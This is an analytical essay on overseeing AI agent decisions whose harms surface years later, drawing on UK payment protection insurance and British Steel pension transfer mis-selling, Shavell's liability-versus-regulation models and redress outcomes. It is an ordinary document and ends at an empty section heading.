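# Overseeing AI agent decisions whose harms appear years later

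## Slow harm and the tools for looking back

Slow harm is harm that becomes visible only years after the decision that caused it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Consumer complains he was given unsuitable advice to change his pension type* describes a British steelworker, called John, who in 2017 took advice to move his pension, then worth over £350,000, from his employer's scheme to a personal pension. The advice firm noted in its fact-find, the standard record of a client's circumstances and aims, that he wanted to retire at 55, ten years before the scheme's normal retirement age, that he feared for the scheme's future and that he wanted control over his money. Based on that record, the recommendation followed from John's own wishes, but he later came to believe that it was unsuitable. Other workers may already be retired when they find out, because the full gap between the income they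 gave up and the income they got shows only once they start to draw their pensions.

AI agents can now take decisions of this kind. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as moving money or buying a product, towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent with customers or the public, and the model provider is the company that makes the AI model the agent runs on. If an advice firm used an agent to recommend pension transfers, the firm would be the deployer, and the model provider might be a technology company that had never heard of the client.

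Latency is the time between a decision and the first sign that it did harm. It matters because most oversight happens early. Review at the time means any check made at or soon after the decision, such as a compliance check, an approval or a look through a sample of files. In another steelworker's case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, such a check could have found plenty of paperwork in order. The file held suitability reports and an "insistent client" letter, in which a client asks to go ahead against advice. The transfer went through in November 2016. The client complained in 2020, and the firm replied that it had advised him to stay in the scheme.

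Both men alleged mis-selling, which means selling or recommending a financial product that is unsuitable for the customer, or misleading the customer about it. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, quotes a regulator's broader definition from 2013: "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers". Under that definition, mis-selling depends on outcomes that nobody reviewing a file in the week of the sale can see.

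Three British bodies deal with the consequences. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has regulated the conduct of financial firms since 2013, when it succeeded the Financial Services Authority. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides individual complaints against firms, and its decisions can bind them. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) pays customers of firms that have failed, using a levy on the rest of the industry.

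### What has to go right for a late remedy

Someone harmed by an old decision recovers the loss only if a whole chain of events holds together. Different tools serve different links.

| What has to happen | Tool | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Complaints, outcome tracking, proxy measures | Customers object, or the deployer follows what became of them. A proxy measure is an early, measurable outcome that helps to predict a late one |
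| Someone reconstructs the decision | Decision log, replay | The log stores what an agent saw, did and gave as its reasons. Replay means running the same or a similar model again on the recorded inputs |
| A reviewer judges it wrong by a fair standard | Lookback review | Reviewers systematically re-examine past decisions |
| Someone finds the victims | Lookback review | The search extends from people who complained to everyone who received a similar decision |
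| Someone measures the loss | Redress scheme | Common rules compensate a whole class of people, by comparison with the counterfactual: what would have happened to each of them after a proper decision |
| Someone able to pay is still liable | Liability, insurance, clawback | A court, an insurer or an employer's contract puts the cost on somebody. A clawback takes back pay or fees already paid because of what came to light later |

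Victims get money only if all six links hold. If each link held for 80 per cent of victims, independently of the others, only about 26 per cent would get any money. Keeping excellent logs would strengthen one link but do little for people who never learn that they have lost anything.

Noticing slow harm is harder than it sounds. In its advice page *British Steel Pension Scheme*, the steelworkers' trade union Community urges members to consider complaining even if they are happy with their transfer, since they may otherwise have less in retirement than they should. A customer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a decision was sound. The National Audit Office found that many people affected by mis-selling in general did not know that a firm had mis-sold them a product or that they could seek redress, and others expected a complaint to achieve nothing.

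Judging the decision is a separate difficulty that better records would not solve. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Consumer complains about the advice given by an independent financial adviser*, a man called David complained about his own transfer out of the British Steel scheme. The firm that had advised him, which was therefore judging its own work, rejected the complaint. It accepted that the new pension was unlikely to match the benefits he had given up, but said David had known this. The two sides agreed on that central fact but disagreed about whether it is proper to recommend a bad bargain to a client who knows it is bad.

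A regulator can relieve victims of some of this work. The FCA's *British Steel pension redress scheme* (2021) explains to former members of the pension scheme that advisers must check the advice they gave and pay for losses that poor advice caused. Customers can expect a letter even if they haven't complained. This addresses both the noticing and finding links, but the adviser still does the checking and must still exist to do it. Between 2010-11 and 2014-15, the FSCS paid consumers £898 million for mis-selling by defunct firms, according to the National Audit Office.

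### Shavell on acting before harm and after it

Much can go wrong with remedies after the event, and Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, provided a framework for deciding when to rely on them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making injurers pay for the harm they do with regulating their conduct in advance. In his framework, which works better depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

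Knowledge often favours liability, because a firm usually knows its own activities better than a regulator does, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Running costs often favour liability too, since courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors must check careful and careless firms alike. The other two determinants count against liability, because a firm that expects to escape suit, or that could not pay the damages, has too little reason to be careful.

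Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put these points into algebra. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* that it causes a harm of size *h*. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability the firm faces a different sum. Its victims sue with probability *q*, and it can pay no more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

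*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

A firm with assets of £400,000 can lose no more than that, even if its advice does £1 million of damage. If the chance of a suit is one in four, its expected loss from that damage is £100,000, so it will take the care that would suit a harm a tenth of the true size.

Long latency lowers both *q* and *y*. The chance of suit falls because victims do not connect a small pension with a meeting many years earlier, or cannot prove the connection. Shavell had health and environmental risks in mind when he observed that a party may escape suit because harm is hard to trace to its source or widely dispersed, but the same reasoning applies here. Ability to pay falls because firms close or pay out their profits before the claims arrive. Asbestos is the classic case. *Compensation for Occupational Disease* (2014) describes inadequate reserves to pay claimants and attributes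 this partly to imperfect foresight of latent health hazards. It adds that long latency also makes it harder to spread risk through insurance, the obvious recourse when a firm's own assets are too small.

The usual correction for a low chance of suit is to raise damages. If an injurer pays with probability *q*, setting damages at *h/q* returns the expected payment to *h* (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). The firm above would then owe £4 million, but it has only £400,000. The correction fails when *q* and *y* are both low, as they tend to be with slow harm.

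Latency also weakens the usual advantages of liability. A firm may know no more than its regulator about what its advice will do in fifteen years, and in an extension of the 1983 model, firms that underestimate a risk fall further short of proper care. Costs also rise when reviewers must reopen old files. According to the National Audit Office, nine firms paid independent reviewers £300 million in a single redress scheme for interest rate hedging products. Still, latency only partly weakens these two determinants, knowledge and cost, and does most harm to the chance of suit and the ability to pay.

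There is evidence that British firms reasoned much as the model predicts. The National Audit Office concluded that many seem to have judged that the immediate gains from mis-selling outweighed any compensation and fines they might have to pay later. It thought that larger fines and redress payments had since substantially reduced this incentive. The delay between sales and complaints made it hard to tell whether mis-selling itself had fallen, since complaints may concern old sales and the FCA's data on complaints to firms did not identify when the alleged mis-selling took place.

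This analysis suggests regulating slow harms in advance, and Shavell's 1984 paper favours direct constraints on activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports some legal scholars' view that AI harms may be latent, like privacy and public health harms, and so suit risk regulation better than litigation. But in Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot see each firm's circumstances must set one standard for all, which is too strict for low-risk firms and too lax for high-risk ones. With AI, regulators may know even less. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once a system is in real-world use, and that scholars have neglected what should happen afterwards.

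These positions can be reconciled. The Shavell model implies that it is best to use regulation and liability together whenever the incentive to take care is somewhat diluted. The regulator can usually set a lower standard than it would need alone, and the threat of liability makes the riskier firms exceed it. Liability adds nothing only when *q* or *y* falls far enough, so the purpose of the retrospective tools is to keep both above that point. Outcome tracking, logs and lookback reviews raise the chance that a firm has to pay for a harmful decision. Insurance and withheld payments keep money available for that payment.

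An AI agent has no assets for a court to reach, so liability has to fall on a person or company behind it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives two reasons for holding one party liable for harm that another causes, as the law does with employers and employees. The first party may know more about reducing the risk, and it may have more money. A small deployer might know its customers well but have little money to compensate them, while a model provider might have the money but not know any particular customer. Making both liable makes more assets available to pay for harm, but it also raises the cost of litigation.

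The other concerns the standard of judgement. Under strict liability an injurer pays for whatever harm it causes, so a court needs to establish the harm and its cause. Under negligence an injurer pays only if it took too little care, so the court must also work out what care was due and what care the injurer took, which is hard to reconstruct for an old decision. Strict liability would reduce that work, but in investment advice it could make firms pay whenever markets did badly, even if the advice was good. A negligence-style test avoids this but creates some uncertainty, which also affects how firms behave. One firm told the National Audit Office that firms had become more reluctant to launch products that someone might later regard as mis-sold.

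### How far the comparison with mis-selling holds

Mis-selling is a good case for studying slow harm, mostly for practical reasons. Firms made very similar decisions about very many customers, so a reviewer who found one bad decision knew where to look for more. Firms also kept files, and the losses have been counted in money. The National Audit Office put compensation for payment protection insurance alone at £22.2 billion or more between April 2011 and November 2015. A deployer whose agent handles thousands of customers is in a similar position, and could keep far fuller records than a human adviser's notes.

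The motives are less similar. Sales staff and their employers had strong financial incentives to sell products such as payment protection insurance, even to customers for whom they were unsuitable. An AI agent earns no commission. Its deployer may well profit from its sales and may have set its goals accordingly, but an agent can also give bad advice because of a flaw in its model or data that benefits nobody. Changing what people earn can influence the managers who chose and supervised the agent, but not the agent itself. If a manager never knew of the flaw, there was also no decision to profit from it that different pay could have changed.

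Some harms from agents' decisions are also harder to put a price on. A firm can refund the premium on an insurance policy. For a pension transfer, an actuary can at least estimate the income the old scheme would have paid. But if an agent wrongly screens someone out of a job, or steers a student towards the wrong course, there is nothing to refund, and how that person's life would otherwise have gone is mostly guesswork. The step in the chain that measures the loss may then fail even when all the others work.

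Financial customers in Britain also have a regulator that can order firms to review past decisions, an ombudsman that is free to use and a fund that pays when firms fail. Many settings where AI agents might work lack this full set of protections, so results from retail finance probably make the tools for looking back seem more effective than they would be elsewhere. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because researchers can study only the mis-selling cases that somebody eventually noticed.

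## Payment protection insurance: two decades of sales that passed review

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if illness, an accident or unemployment stops them earning. Lenders sold it alongside personal loans, credit cards and mortgages. The typical buyer had come to borrow money. In 2007 customers took out nearly 95 per cent of new policies at the same time as the credit, according to Out-Law News (2009).

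Some customers paid for the cover monthly. Others bought a single-premium policy, where the lender added the whole price to the loan at the start and charged interest on it. Suppose a lender adds a £2,000 premium to a five-year loan at 10 per cent. Over the five years, the customer pays about £2,550 for the cover. If they repay the loan after two years, they still owe about £1,320 of the premium, but a refund in proportion to the three unused years would give them only £1,200. Many policies refunded less than that. In the High Court judgment *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, Ouseley (2011) summarises an argument by the banks' own barrister that single-premium policies were very common. On some policies, the cover also ended before the loan did.

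PPI could add £3,000 to the cost of a £7,500 five-year loan, according to *Protection money stake your claim*, a guide from the consumer organisation Which? *Protection racket*, which the charity Citizens Advice based on evidence from 270 of its advice bureaux, found that exclusion clauses and administrative barriers stopped many of its clients from claiming. Michele Barker had a policy on her credit card for 20 years that would never have paid out, according to the BBC's *PPI deadline prompted millions of new cases, says regulator*. She eventually received £22,500, much of it interest.

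Lenders took commission out of the premium, often without disclosing it, and typically had a profit share too. The FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints* (2017) explains that under a profit share the lender got back some of the premium money that the insurer had not spent on claims. So a lender could earn more when fewer customers claimed. The Independent's *OFT starts payment protection inquiry* reports a Credit Suisse estimate that PPI brought in more than 10 per cent of gross profits at Barclays, Lloyds TSB and two other banks. Sales staff also had incentives to sell PPI.

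### The scale

Firms sold most of the policies between 1990 and 2010, though MacErlean, in *Counting the cost, as PPI claims deadline passes*, traces some back to the 1970s. In answer to a freedom of information request, the FCA estimated that firms had sold 52 to 64 million policies in total. By the time of the FCA's final report on PPI, *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* (2020), customers had made over 32.4 million complaints and firms had paid over £38 billion.

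The FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* records a total of £38.3 billion up to the end of December 2019. The FCA then stopped updating the series because of the pandemic, while firms were still working through complaints, so the true total is higher. MacErlean puts the cost including administration at about £49 billion.

Dividing complaints by policies does not give the share of victims who came forward, because some people complained twice and many complainants turned out never to have had PPI.

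### Who saw what, and when

The FCA's *History of payment protection insurance (PPI) regulation* gives the dates of the regulators' own work, and Citizens Advice's *Banks ‘paying the price’ for PPI scandal* gives the dates of the charity's warnings. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's consumer and competition authority, could refer a whole market to the Competition Commission for investigation. It referred PPI in February 2007 (*Payment protection insurance (PPI) market investigation reference (OFT)*), and the Competition Commission announced the result in *PPI* (2009). A super-complaint is a formal complaint by a consumer body about a whole market, and a mystery shop is a test in which a researcher poses as a customer.

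| Date | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Citizens Advice | Published evidence of mis-selling and poor service |
| 2003 | Citizens Advice | Found that fewer than a quarter of its debt clients with PPI could claim on it |
| 2005 | FSA | Took over regulation of PPI, reviewed 45 firms and found poor selling |
| September 2005 | Citizens Advice | Made a super-complaint to the OFT |
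| 2006 | FSA | Reviewed 40 firms and found some still treating customers unfairly |
| February 2007 | OFT | Referred the market to the Competition Commission |
| 2007 | FSA | Visited 150 firms, ran 114 mystery shops, found serious failings and increased fines |
| July 2008 | Financial Ombudsman Service | Warned the FSA that individual complaints could not fix a systemic problem |
| 2008 | FSA | Ran 271 more mystery shops and found that firms were still breaking the rules |
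| January 2009 | Competition Commission | Found little or no competition and announced a ban on selling PPI with credit or for seven days afterwards |
| August 2010 | FSA | Published new measures on handling PPI complaints |
| April 2011 | High Court | Dismissed the banks' challenge to those measures |
| November 2014 | Supreme Court | Ruled on undisclosed commission in the *Plevin* case |
| August 2017 to August 2019 | FCA | Ran a campaign before a final deadline for complaints |

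Citizens Advice published its first warning sixteen years before the High Court ruling. Even the announced remedies took time. The banks' regulator and the competition authorities were both working on the problem by 2007, but the Competition Commission was still reconsidering its point-of-sale ban in October 2010, after a tribunal had sent the decision back. Its *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) covers that reconsideration.

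The penalties were also small. Between 2005 and 2010 the FSA fined 24 firms a total of £13 million for failings in PPI sales. Annual premium income had reached £5.5 billion, according to an FSA speech reported in Insurance Post's *FSA*, so five years of fines came to less than one day's premiums. The ombudsman told the FSA in 2008 that the people who had complained to it were a "tiny fraction" of those entitled to redress. In Shavell's terms, the chance that a firm would have to pay for any given bad sale was very low, so firms had little reason to stop.

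### Why the checks let the sales through

Between 2005 and 2008, the detailed rules on selling insurance were mostly about giving customers information. In a face-to-face sale, the firm had to give the customer a policy summary and a statement of the price, and tell them it was important to read the summary. A reviewer could confirm most of this from the file. The banks told the High Court that they had adapted their sales training, procedures and proof of compliance to these rules.

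When a firm recommended a policy, it also had to take reasonable steps to ensure the policy suited the customer. But many sales involved no recommendation, and the rules for those sales had wide gaps. An FSA official, whose evidence Ouseley describes, gave three examples. No specific rule prohibited selling PPI to someone who could never claim on it, even if the seller knew this. In a sale without advice, no specific rule prevented a policy from costing more than it could ever pay out. A seller who knew that a customer would probably refinance soon could still sell them a single-premium policy with a poor refund. The official accepted that some of these sales might break other specific rules, depending on the facts.

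Even when a bank gave advice, it did not necessarily have to address price. In *Harrison v Black Horse* (2010), the judge held that a bank advising a customer on a single PPI product had no duty to say whether the policy was expensive, because cost could be judged only by comparison with other products, and the bank was not advising on those. The judge had the whole history in front of him, so a compliance officer checking the file in the week of the sale could hardly have been expected to object to the bank's silence on price.

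A reviewer can learn very little from a single file about whether insurance is worth buying, because a borrower who stays healthy and employed gets no payout from a good policy either. Poor value becomes visible when someone adds up the premiums from thousands of customers and compares them with the claims. According to Which?, the OFT found that PPI insurers paid out only 20 per cent of premiums in claims, against 82 per cent for car insurance and 54 per cent for house insurance. A reviewer could pass every file in a sample without seeing that figure. An auditor who read an AI agent's sales conversations one at a time would have the same difficulty.

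Still, the FSA's reviews did find poor selling in 2005, its first year in charge, and kept finding it. Mystery shoppers had an advantage over file reviewers because they heard the sales pitch. A salesman might praise the cover, skip the exclusions and then hand over a compliant summary, which would end up in the file. The ombudsman thought balanced paperwork would probably not make up for a one-sided pitch.

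PPI involved two separate failures. Reviews of individual sales were poor at detecting the defect, and when better methods did detect it, the regulator responded too weakly to stop the sales. In 2016, some firms and consumer representatives told the National Audit Office (NAO) that the FCA still relied too much on disclosure requirements. The NAO recommended that the FCA consider having firms test directly whether customers understood what they were buying.

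### What was knowable early

Before the first customer signed, the lender knew its commission and refund terms, and it could compare a customer's age and employment with the exclusions. Once policies had run for a few years, insurers also knew how much they collected in premiums and paid out in claims.

The early outside evidence was weaker than it looks now. Citizens Advice found in 2003 that fewer than a quarter of its debt clients with PPI could claim, but people who seek help with debt are not typical borrowers, so the finding could not show how many policies firms had mis-sold across the market. The claims ratio could not show this either. It suggested that customers as a group were getting poor value, but some did claim successfully, and the FCA has always rejected the view that every sale was a mis-sale. These figures were good grounds for an investigation but little use for deciding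 who should get money.

Other things could not be known at the time of sale, such as which borrowers would lose their jobs or repay early, and whether a customer would have bought the policy after a fair explanation. The FSA eventually dealt with the last of these by saying that firms should assume, unless there was evidence to the contrary, that the customer would not have bought the policy if the sale was substantially flawed.

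Officials did not foresee the eventual bill either. In April 2011 the estimated cost to the industry of the FSA's new measures was £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011). Firms eventually paid about twelve times the upper figure. The comparison is rough because the later total includes redress that firms would have owed anyway, as well as redress for undisclosed commission, which became a separate ground for payment only after 2014. Still, a firm that had set money aside based on the official estimate would have been badly short.

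### The banks' challenge

In August 2010, the FSA published measures in response to what it called "widespread weaknesses" in past selling. It told firms how to assess complaints, listed common failings in sales, and told any firm that found a recurring problem to consider customers who had not complained. The British Bankers Association (BBA), the banks' trade body, went to court. According to Retail Banker International, it objected that the FSA and the ombudsman were applying new, consumer-friendly rules to old sales.

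The legal argument centred on the structure of the FSA's rulebook, which set eleven broad Principles above detailed rules on selling insurance. The Principles required firms, for example, to treat customers fairly and to communicate in a way that was "clear, fair and not misleading". Customers could sue a firm for breaking the detailed rules but not for breaching the Principles alone. The BBA argued that the Principles therefore could not give rise to compensation. It also argued that a firm that followed the FSA's detailed rules for a type of sale had met its obligations, and that the FSA could not use the Principles to add more. Finally, it argued that the FSA had bypassed the specific procedure Parliament had created for industry-wide redress, which included safeguards for firms.

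Ouseley rejected the first argument because the law only stopped customers from suing over the Principles. The ombudsman still had to decide what was "fair and reasonable", and would fail in that duty by ignoring the Principles. Ouseley rejected the second argument because the Principles were "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", and firms always had to comply with both. The Principles had applied to PPI sales since 2005, and earlier regulators had used broadly similar statements, so he thought the FSA had changed its emphasis but not its standard. The court dismissed the challenge on every ground.

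This is a good answer to the claim that the standard was new. I think it is a less complete answer to the claim that firms could not have known what the standard required, which is a different complaint and was not really the one before the court. <br>

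## Pension transfers: advice whose cost shows only at retirement

Advisers who recommended pension transfers had less excuse than PPI sellers for not knowing the standard. The FCA (2026), defending its own record, points out that since 2007 the rules have presumed a transfer to be unsuitable unless the firm can clearly show that it is in the customer's best interests. Ten years after that rule came in, nearly 8,000 members of the British Steel Pension Scheme transferred out, and the FCA estimates that 46 per cent of the advice they received was unsuitable.

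A defined benefit pension guarantees its members an income for life, based on their salary and years of service. The employer bears the risk if the scheme's investments do badly. In a transfer, the member gives up this income and the scheme pays a lump sum into a personal pension. From then on the member bears the investment risk, and the money can run out unless they use it to buy an annuity, which is a guaranteed income for life from an insurer.

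Clients are poorly placed to judge advice on whether to transfer a pension. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against the FCA, quotes a description of this advice given to MPs in 2022: "the most complex piece of advice people can take". The right answer depends on how long the client will live and what investments will earn over several decades. After a transfer, the client can look up the fund's value, which may well be rising, but that figure does not show what it would cost to buy back the pension income they gave up. Someone who transfers at 45 may not compare the two until 65, and if they spend the fund gradually, they may not run short until their eighties.

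### The personal pensions of 1988 to 1994

Britain had already had one pension scandal of this kind. After personal pensions arrived in 1988, sellers persuaded many people to leave their employers' schemes or not to join them, and many missed out on employer contributions. In October 1994 the Securities and Investments Board, a forerunner of the FSA, began an industry-wide review. It ran in two phases until June 2002, so someone who took bad advice in 1988 could have waited fourteen years for an answer.

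By October 2002 firms had reviewed 1,570,079 personal pension cases, found a loss in 1,099,907 of them (70 per cent) and paid compensation in just over a million, according to a minister's answers in Hansard's *personal pensions sales* (2002). The Independent's *Cost of pension mis-selling reaches £11.8bn, says FSA* includes £300 million for a related product in the £11.8 billion. It also reports that nearly two million people were compensated, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's count. The FSA fined 346 uncooperative firms a total of £9.6 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the compensation.

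One of the review's conclusions, which the Complaints Commissioner quotes, was that "firms simply did not abide by the regulatory rules". The 2007 presumption made the transfer rules stricter and clearer, but what happened at British Steel suggests that unclear rules had not been the main problem.

### British Steel

The British Steel Pension Scheme had about 130,000 members and £13.3 billion of assets, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022). Its sponsor, Tata Steel UK, reported losses of £2 billion over five years and wanted to separate from the scheme. The Pensions Regulator approved the main terms of the separation in August 2017. Between October and 22 December, members had to choose between a new scheme with smaller future increases and the old one, which was about to enter the Pension Protection Fund, where benefits are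 typically somewhat reduced.

About 44,000 members who had not yet started drawing their pensions could also transfer out altogether, and had until 16 February 2018 to send in their papers. In the previous ten years an average of 166 members a year had transferred. This time 7,834 did, taking £2.8 billion with them. The average transfer was worth £365,000. Many members distrusted the company and did not want their savings in anything connected to it. Few had ever used a financial adviser, but the law required them to take advice if their pension was worth more than £30,000, so about 95 per cent of those who left had advice from a regulated firm.

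Most of the advisers earned a fee only if the client transferred, which is called contingent charging. An adviser who charged 2 per cent would earn £7,300 from the average transfer and nothing for telling the client to stay. The FCA estimates that 79 per cent of members who took advice went on to transfer. Some had probably made up their minds before they met an adviser, so the fee cannot explain the whole figure. But 79 per cent is high given that a rule told advisers to start by assuming a transfer was wrong.

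The sudden rise in transfers was visible at the time to the scheme's trustees and administrators, who held the data on transfer requests, but not to the FCA, which did not regulate them. Someone with that data could have raised the alarm by counting the requests, without reviewing individual files. Of an estimated 369 advice firms involved, only five were large enough for the FCA to supervise regularly. The FCA dates its first "actionable intelligence" to 7 and 8 November 2017. In December it helped the trustees send a letter urging caution to about 12,000 members who had asked for a quotation. By January 2018, 2,054 transfers had gone through, and nearly three-quarters of the eventual total were still to come.

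### How the files passed

To overcome the presumption, a firm had to show that the transfer was right for the client, and the adviser wrote the file used to show it. The adviser could justify the transfer by citing a client's wish for control or early retirement, like those in John's fact-find. In 2014 the FCA had reviewed advice on transfers that employers were encouraging with improved offers, and it judged a third of the advice unsuitable. The Complaints Commissioner says the advice was often "process driven". Advisers used generic templates and relied heavily on the critical yield, the investment return a fund would need to match the old pension, while neglecting the client's tax position and capacity to bear losses. As with PPI, a file like that would satisfy a reviewer who checked only that the documents were there.

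Reviewers who examined transfer advice closely often could not tell whether it was suitable. When the FCA examined 88 recommendations from 2015 and 2016, it rated 17 per cent unsuitable and another 36 per cent unclear. The National Audit Office reports that, for British Steel, the FCA estimated that 47 per cent of the advice was unsuitable and 32 per cent was unclear, which leaves 21 per cent clearly suitable.

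The FCA now says that firms gave suitable advice in an estimated 54 per cent of cases. That is simply the remainder after its latest estimate of 46 per cent unsuitable, so it seems to count unclear files as suitable. But the presumption puts the burden of proof on the firm, and a firm has not met that burden if its file doesn't show whether the transfer was suitable.

Later the FCA made firms review their own British Steel advice. The firms rated 1,073 cases suitable and 1,079 unsuitable, according to a joint report by the FCA, the ombudsman and the FSCS. The share rated unsuitable is close to the FCA's own estimate, which is some reassurance that firms did not just clear themselves. Individual verdicts were less reliable. By April 2024 the ombudsman had resolved 344 complaints made during the review and upheld 55 per cent of them. People who complain are not a random sample, so this does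 not mean that firms got half their verdicts wrong. In one case, a firm told a steelworker that its advice had been suitable, but an ombudsman investigator found that it had misapplied the rules, and the firm agreed to calculate what it owed him.

Advisers can also deceive the people who oversee them. In September 2026 the FCA announced a ban and a £742,700 fine for an adviser who, it says, gave transfer advice without the necessary qualifications. His 53 clients included four British Steel members, according to Professional Adviser's *DB transfer adviser hit with provisional FCA ban and £742,700 fine* (2026). A larger firm was responsible for supervising him, and the FCA says he misled it about his part in the transfers and destroyed client records, according to International Adviser's *FCA bans and fines adviser who 'recklessly' gave DB pension transfer advice*. He has taken the case to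 the Upper Tribunal, so these findings are provisional.

### Was the regulator too slow?

In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner upheld a complaint from 189 former members that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve". The FCA had warned of poor transfer advice in its own reviews before 2017, yet it left contingent charging in place and did not raise the qualifications advisers needed. During the crucial months it did not know which firms were advising steelworkers, though the Commissioner thought it could have found out by writing to every firm permitted to give transfer advice.

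The FCA rejected the steelworkers' complaints in April 2024 and later rejected the Commissioner's finding too. It argues that it should be judged on whether it acted reasonably given the information it had at the time. It banned contingent charging from 1 October 2020, with limited exceptions. It says it could not have done so immediately because a major rule change requires consultation and a cost-benefit analysis, and because a sudden ban might have left some people unable to get advice.

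The FCA is right that a ban looks easier in hindsight than it was. The worry about access to advice also had some basis, because the number of firms offering transfer advice has since more than halved. But in June 2017, with the British Steel restructuring under way, the FCA was consulting on whether to drop the presumption against transfers, an idea it abandoned the following March. Procedure alone therefore does not explain why the ban took so long. The FCA concludes in its latest evaluation, which it cites in its summary of the dispute, that the ban and other changes have reduced the scope for harm.

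The FCA was also slow to arrange redress. At first it relied on steelworkers to complain, which it considered the quickest and most proportionate approach. By March 2022 only 25 per cent of those who had received advice to transfer had complained. FCA research found that many did not know whether their advice had been unsuitable, or felt uncomfortable complaining to their adviser. By April 2021 the FCA had concluded that complaints were not enough, but its redress scheme began only in February 2023, about five years after most of the transfers.

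### What each route paid

By then many steelworkers had already been through another route. The joint report's figures run to April 2024.

| Route | Cases | Unsuitable advice | People offered money | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSCS claims before the scheme | 1,768 | 1,559 | 1,257 | £69.7m | £55,000 |
| Independent expert review | 262 | 166 | 119 | £19.3m | £162,000 |
| Ombudsman complaints before the scheme | Nearly 1,500 | 86% of those it decided | Not known | At least £8.4m | Not known |
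| Redress scheme | 2,186 | 1,079 | 360 | £8.7m | £24,000 |

Compensation totals about £106 million for at least 1,870 people. About 70 per cent of it came from the FSCS, including £5 million of the redress scheme's payments, because so many of the advice firms had failed. The FSCS capped its payments at £50,000 or £85,000, depending on when the firm failed. In the British Steel claims it had resolved by early 2022, the average loss was £82,600 and the largest was £489,000. The caps help explain why the expert review, which covered far fewer people, offered about three times as much per person.

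The FCA's *Over £100m in redress offered to former British Steel pension scheme members* gives £50 million as the original estimate of what the redress scheme would pay. Firms judged the advice unsuitable in about half of the cases they reviewed under the scheme, which was not much less than expected. But 70 per cent of the people with unsuitable advice were owed nothing. Across all the routes to redress, 1,744 people had received unsuitable advice but were owed nothing. Brian Nimmo of the consultancy Broadstone told Pensions Expert that there was a "glaring disparity" between people assessed early and people assessed late.

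### Why the loss shrank

Redress is meant to top up the client's fund so that it can buy the income the old scheme would have paid. The firm works out what that income would cost today and pays any shortfall in the fund. The cost depends heavily on the discount rate, the return that money set aside now could earn before each payment is due. If safe bonds yield more, an insurer needs less money today to promise the same income.

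A simplified example shows how much this matters. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real client. Suppose someone gave up a pension of £10,000 a year, payable for 25 years with the first payment a year from now. If *P* is the yearly pension, *n* the number of years and *r* the discount rate, its value today is

*V = P × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r*.

Whether the firm owes compensation for the same advice can depend on the discount rate alone. At 1 per cent, the lost pension is worth about £220,000, so a client whose transferred fund stands at £180,000 has lost about £40,000. At 5 per cent, the pension is worth about £141,000, so the same client has a surplus of about £39,000 and the firm owes nothing. The loss disappears at a rate of about 2.7 per cent.

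Real calculations also have to allow for inflation, life expectancy and benefits for a surviving spouse. The result is even more sensitive to the discount rate when retirement is further away. If the same pension started ten years later, raising the rate from 1 to 5 per cent would cut its value by 57 per cent instead of 36.

Actuarial consultancies use standard examples to track the compensation due for bad transfer advice. One example is a person who left a defined benefit scheme in 2018, aged 50, giving up £10,000 a year. In early 2022 that person would have been due £165,000, according to William-Smith, in *Compensation falling for ill-advised DB transfers thanks to high gilt yields* (gilts are British government bonds). In a similar example from Broadstone, the loss was about £56,000 in the second quarter of 2023 and about £2,000 at the end of 2024. By the third quarter of 2026 it had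 become a gain of £59,000, according to Actuarial Post's *DB transfer compensation estimated to fall again for Q3 2026*. The two consultancies may use different assumptions, and the FCA changed its rules for the calculation in 2023, so the fall from £165,000 to £56,000 is only a rough guide. Broadstone's figures come from a single series and still changed by £115,000 between 2023 and 2026.

Another tracker, from the consultancy First Actuarial, covers a portfolio of hypothetical cases. Redress on this tracker peaked at more than 35 per cent of the total transferred at the start of 2022 and was heading below 2.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *UK pension redress level falling to lowest ever level* (2026). The firm warns that market movements could easily raise it again.

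Losses vanished because many funds held investments that did not fall with the price of annuities and that later did well. Broadstone's example assumes such a fund. Higher interest rates alone would not have erased the losses. If the client in the worked example had held bonds that paid out in step with the lost pension, the fund would have fallen by the same 36 per cent, to about £115,000, and the client would still be about £26,000 short.

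In the 1990s review, by comparison, 70 per cent of the cases examined showed a loss. Many of the people who lost out had missed employers' contributions, which rising interest rates would not have restored. Long-term interest rates were in any case falling for much of the period, which made guaranteed incomes more expensive.

Since the assumptions change every three months, a firm can also gain by waiting. Some steelworkers allege that advisers delayed their calculations after the government's mini-budget of September 2022, when annuity prices dropped, and that offers of significant sums then fell to zero. The ombudsman told the FCA that it had no evidence of this, and the FCA says some delays had genuine causes, such as the need to find an actuary. But the Complaints Commissioner received evidence that firms had taken an excessively long time without giving valid reasons, though this does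 not prove that they delayed to gain from market changes. The FCA has agreed to look at evidence that firms missed the three-month deadline for making an offer.

### No loss, or an unpaid risk

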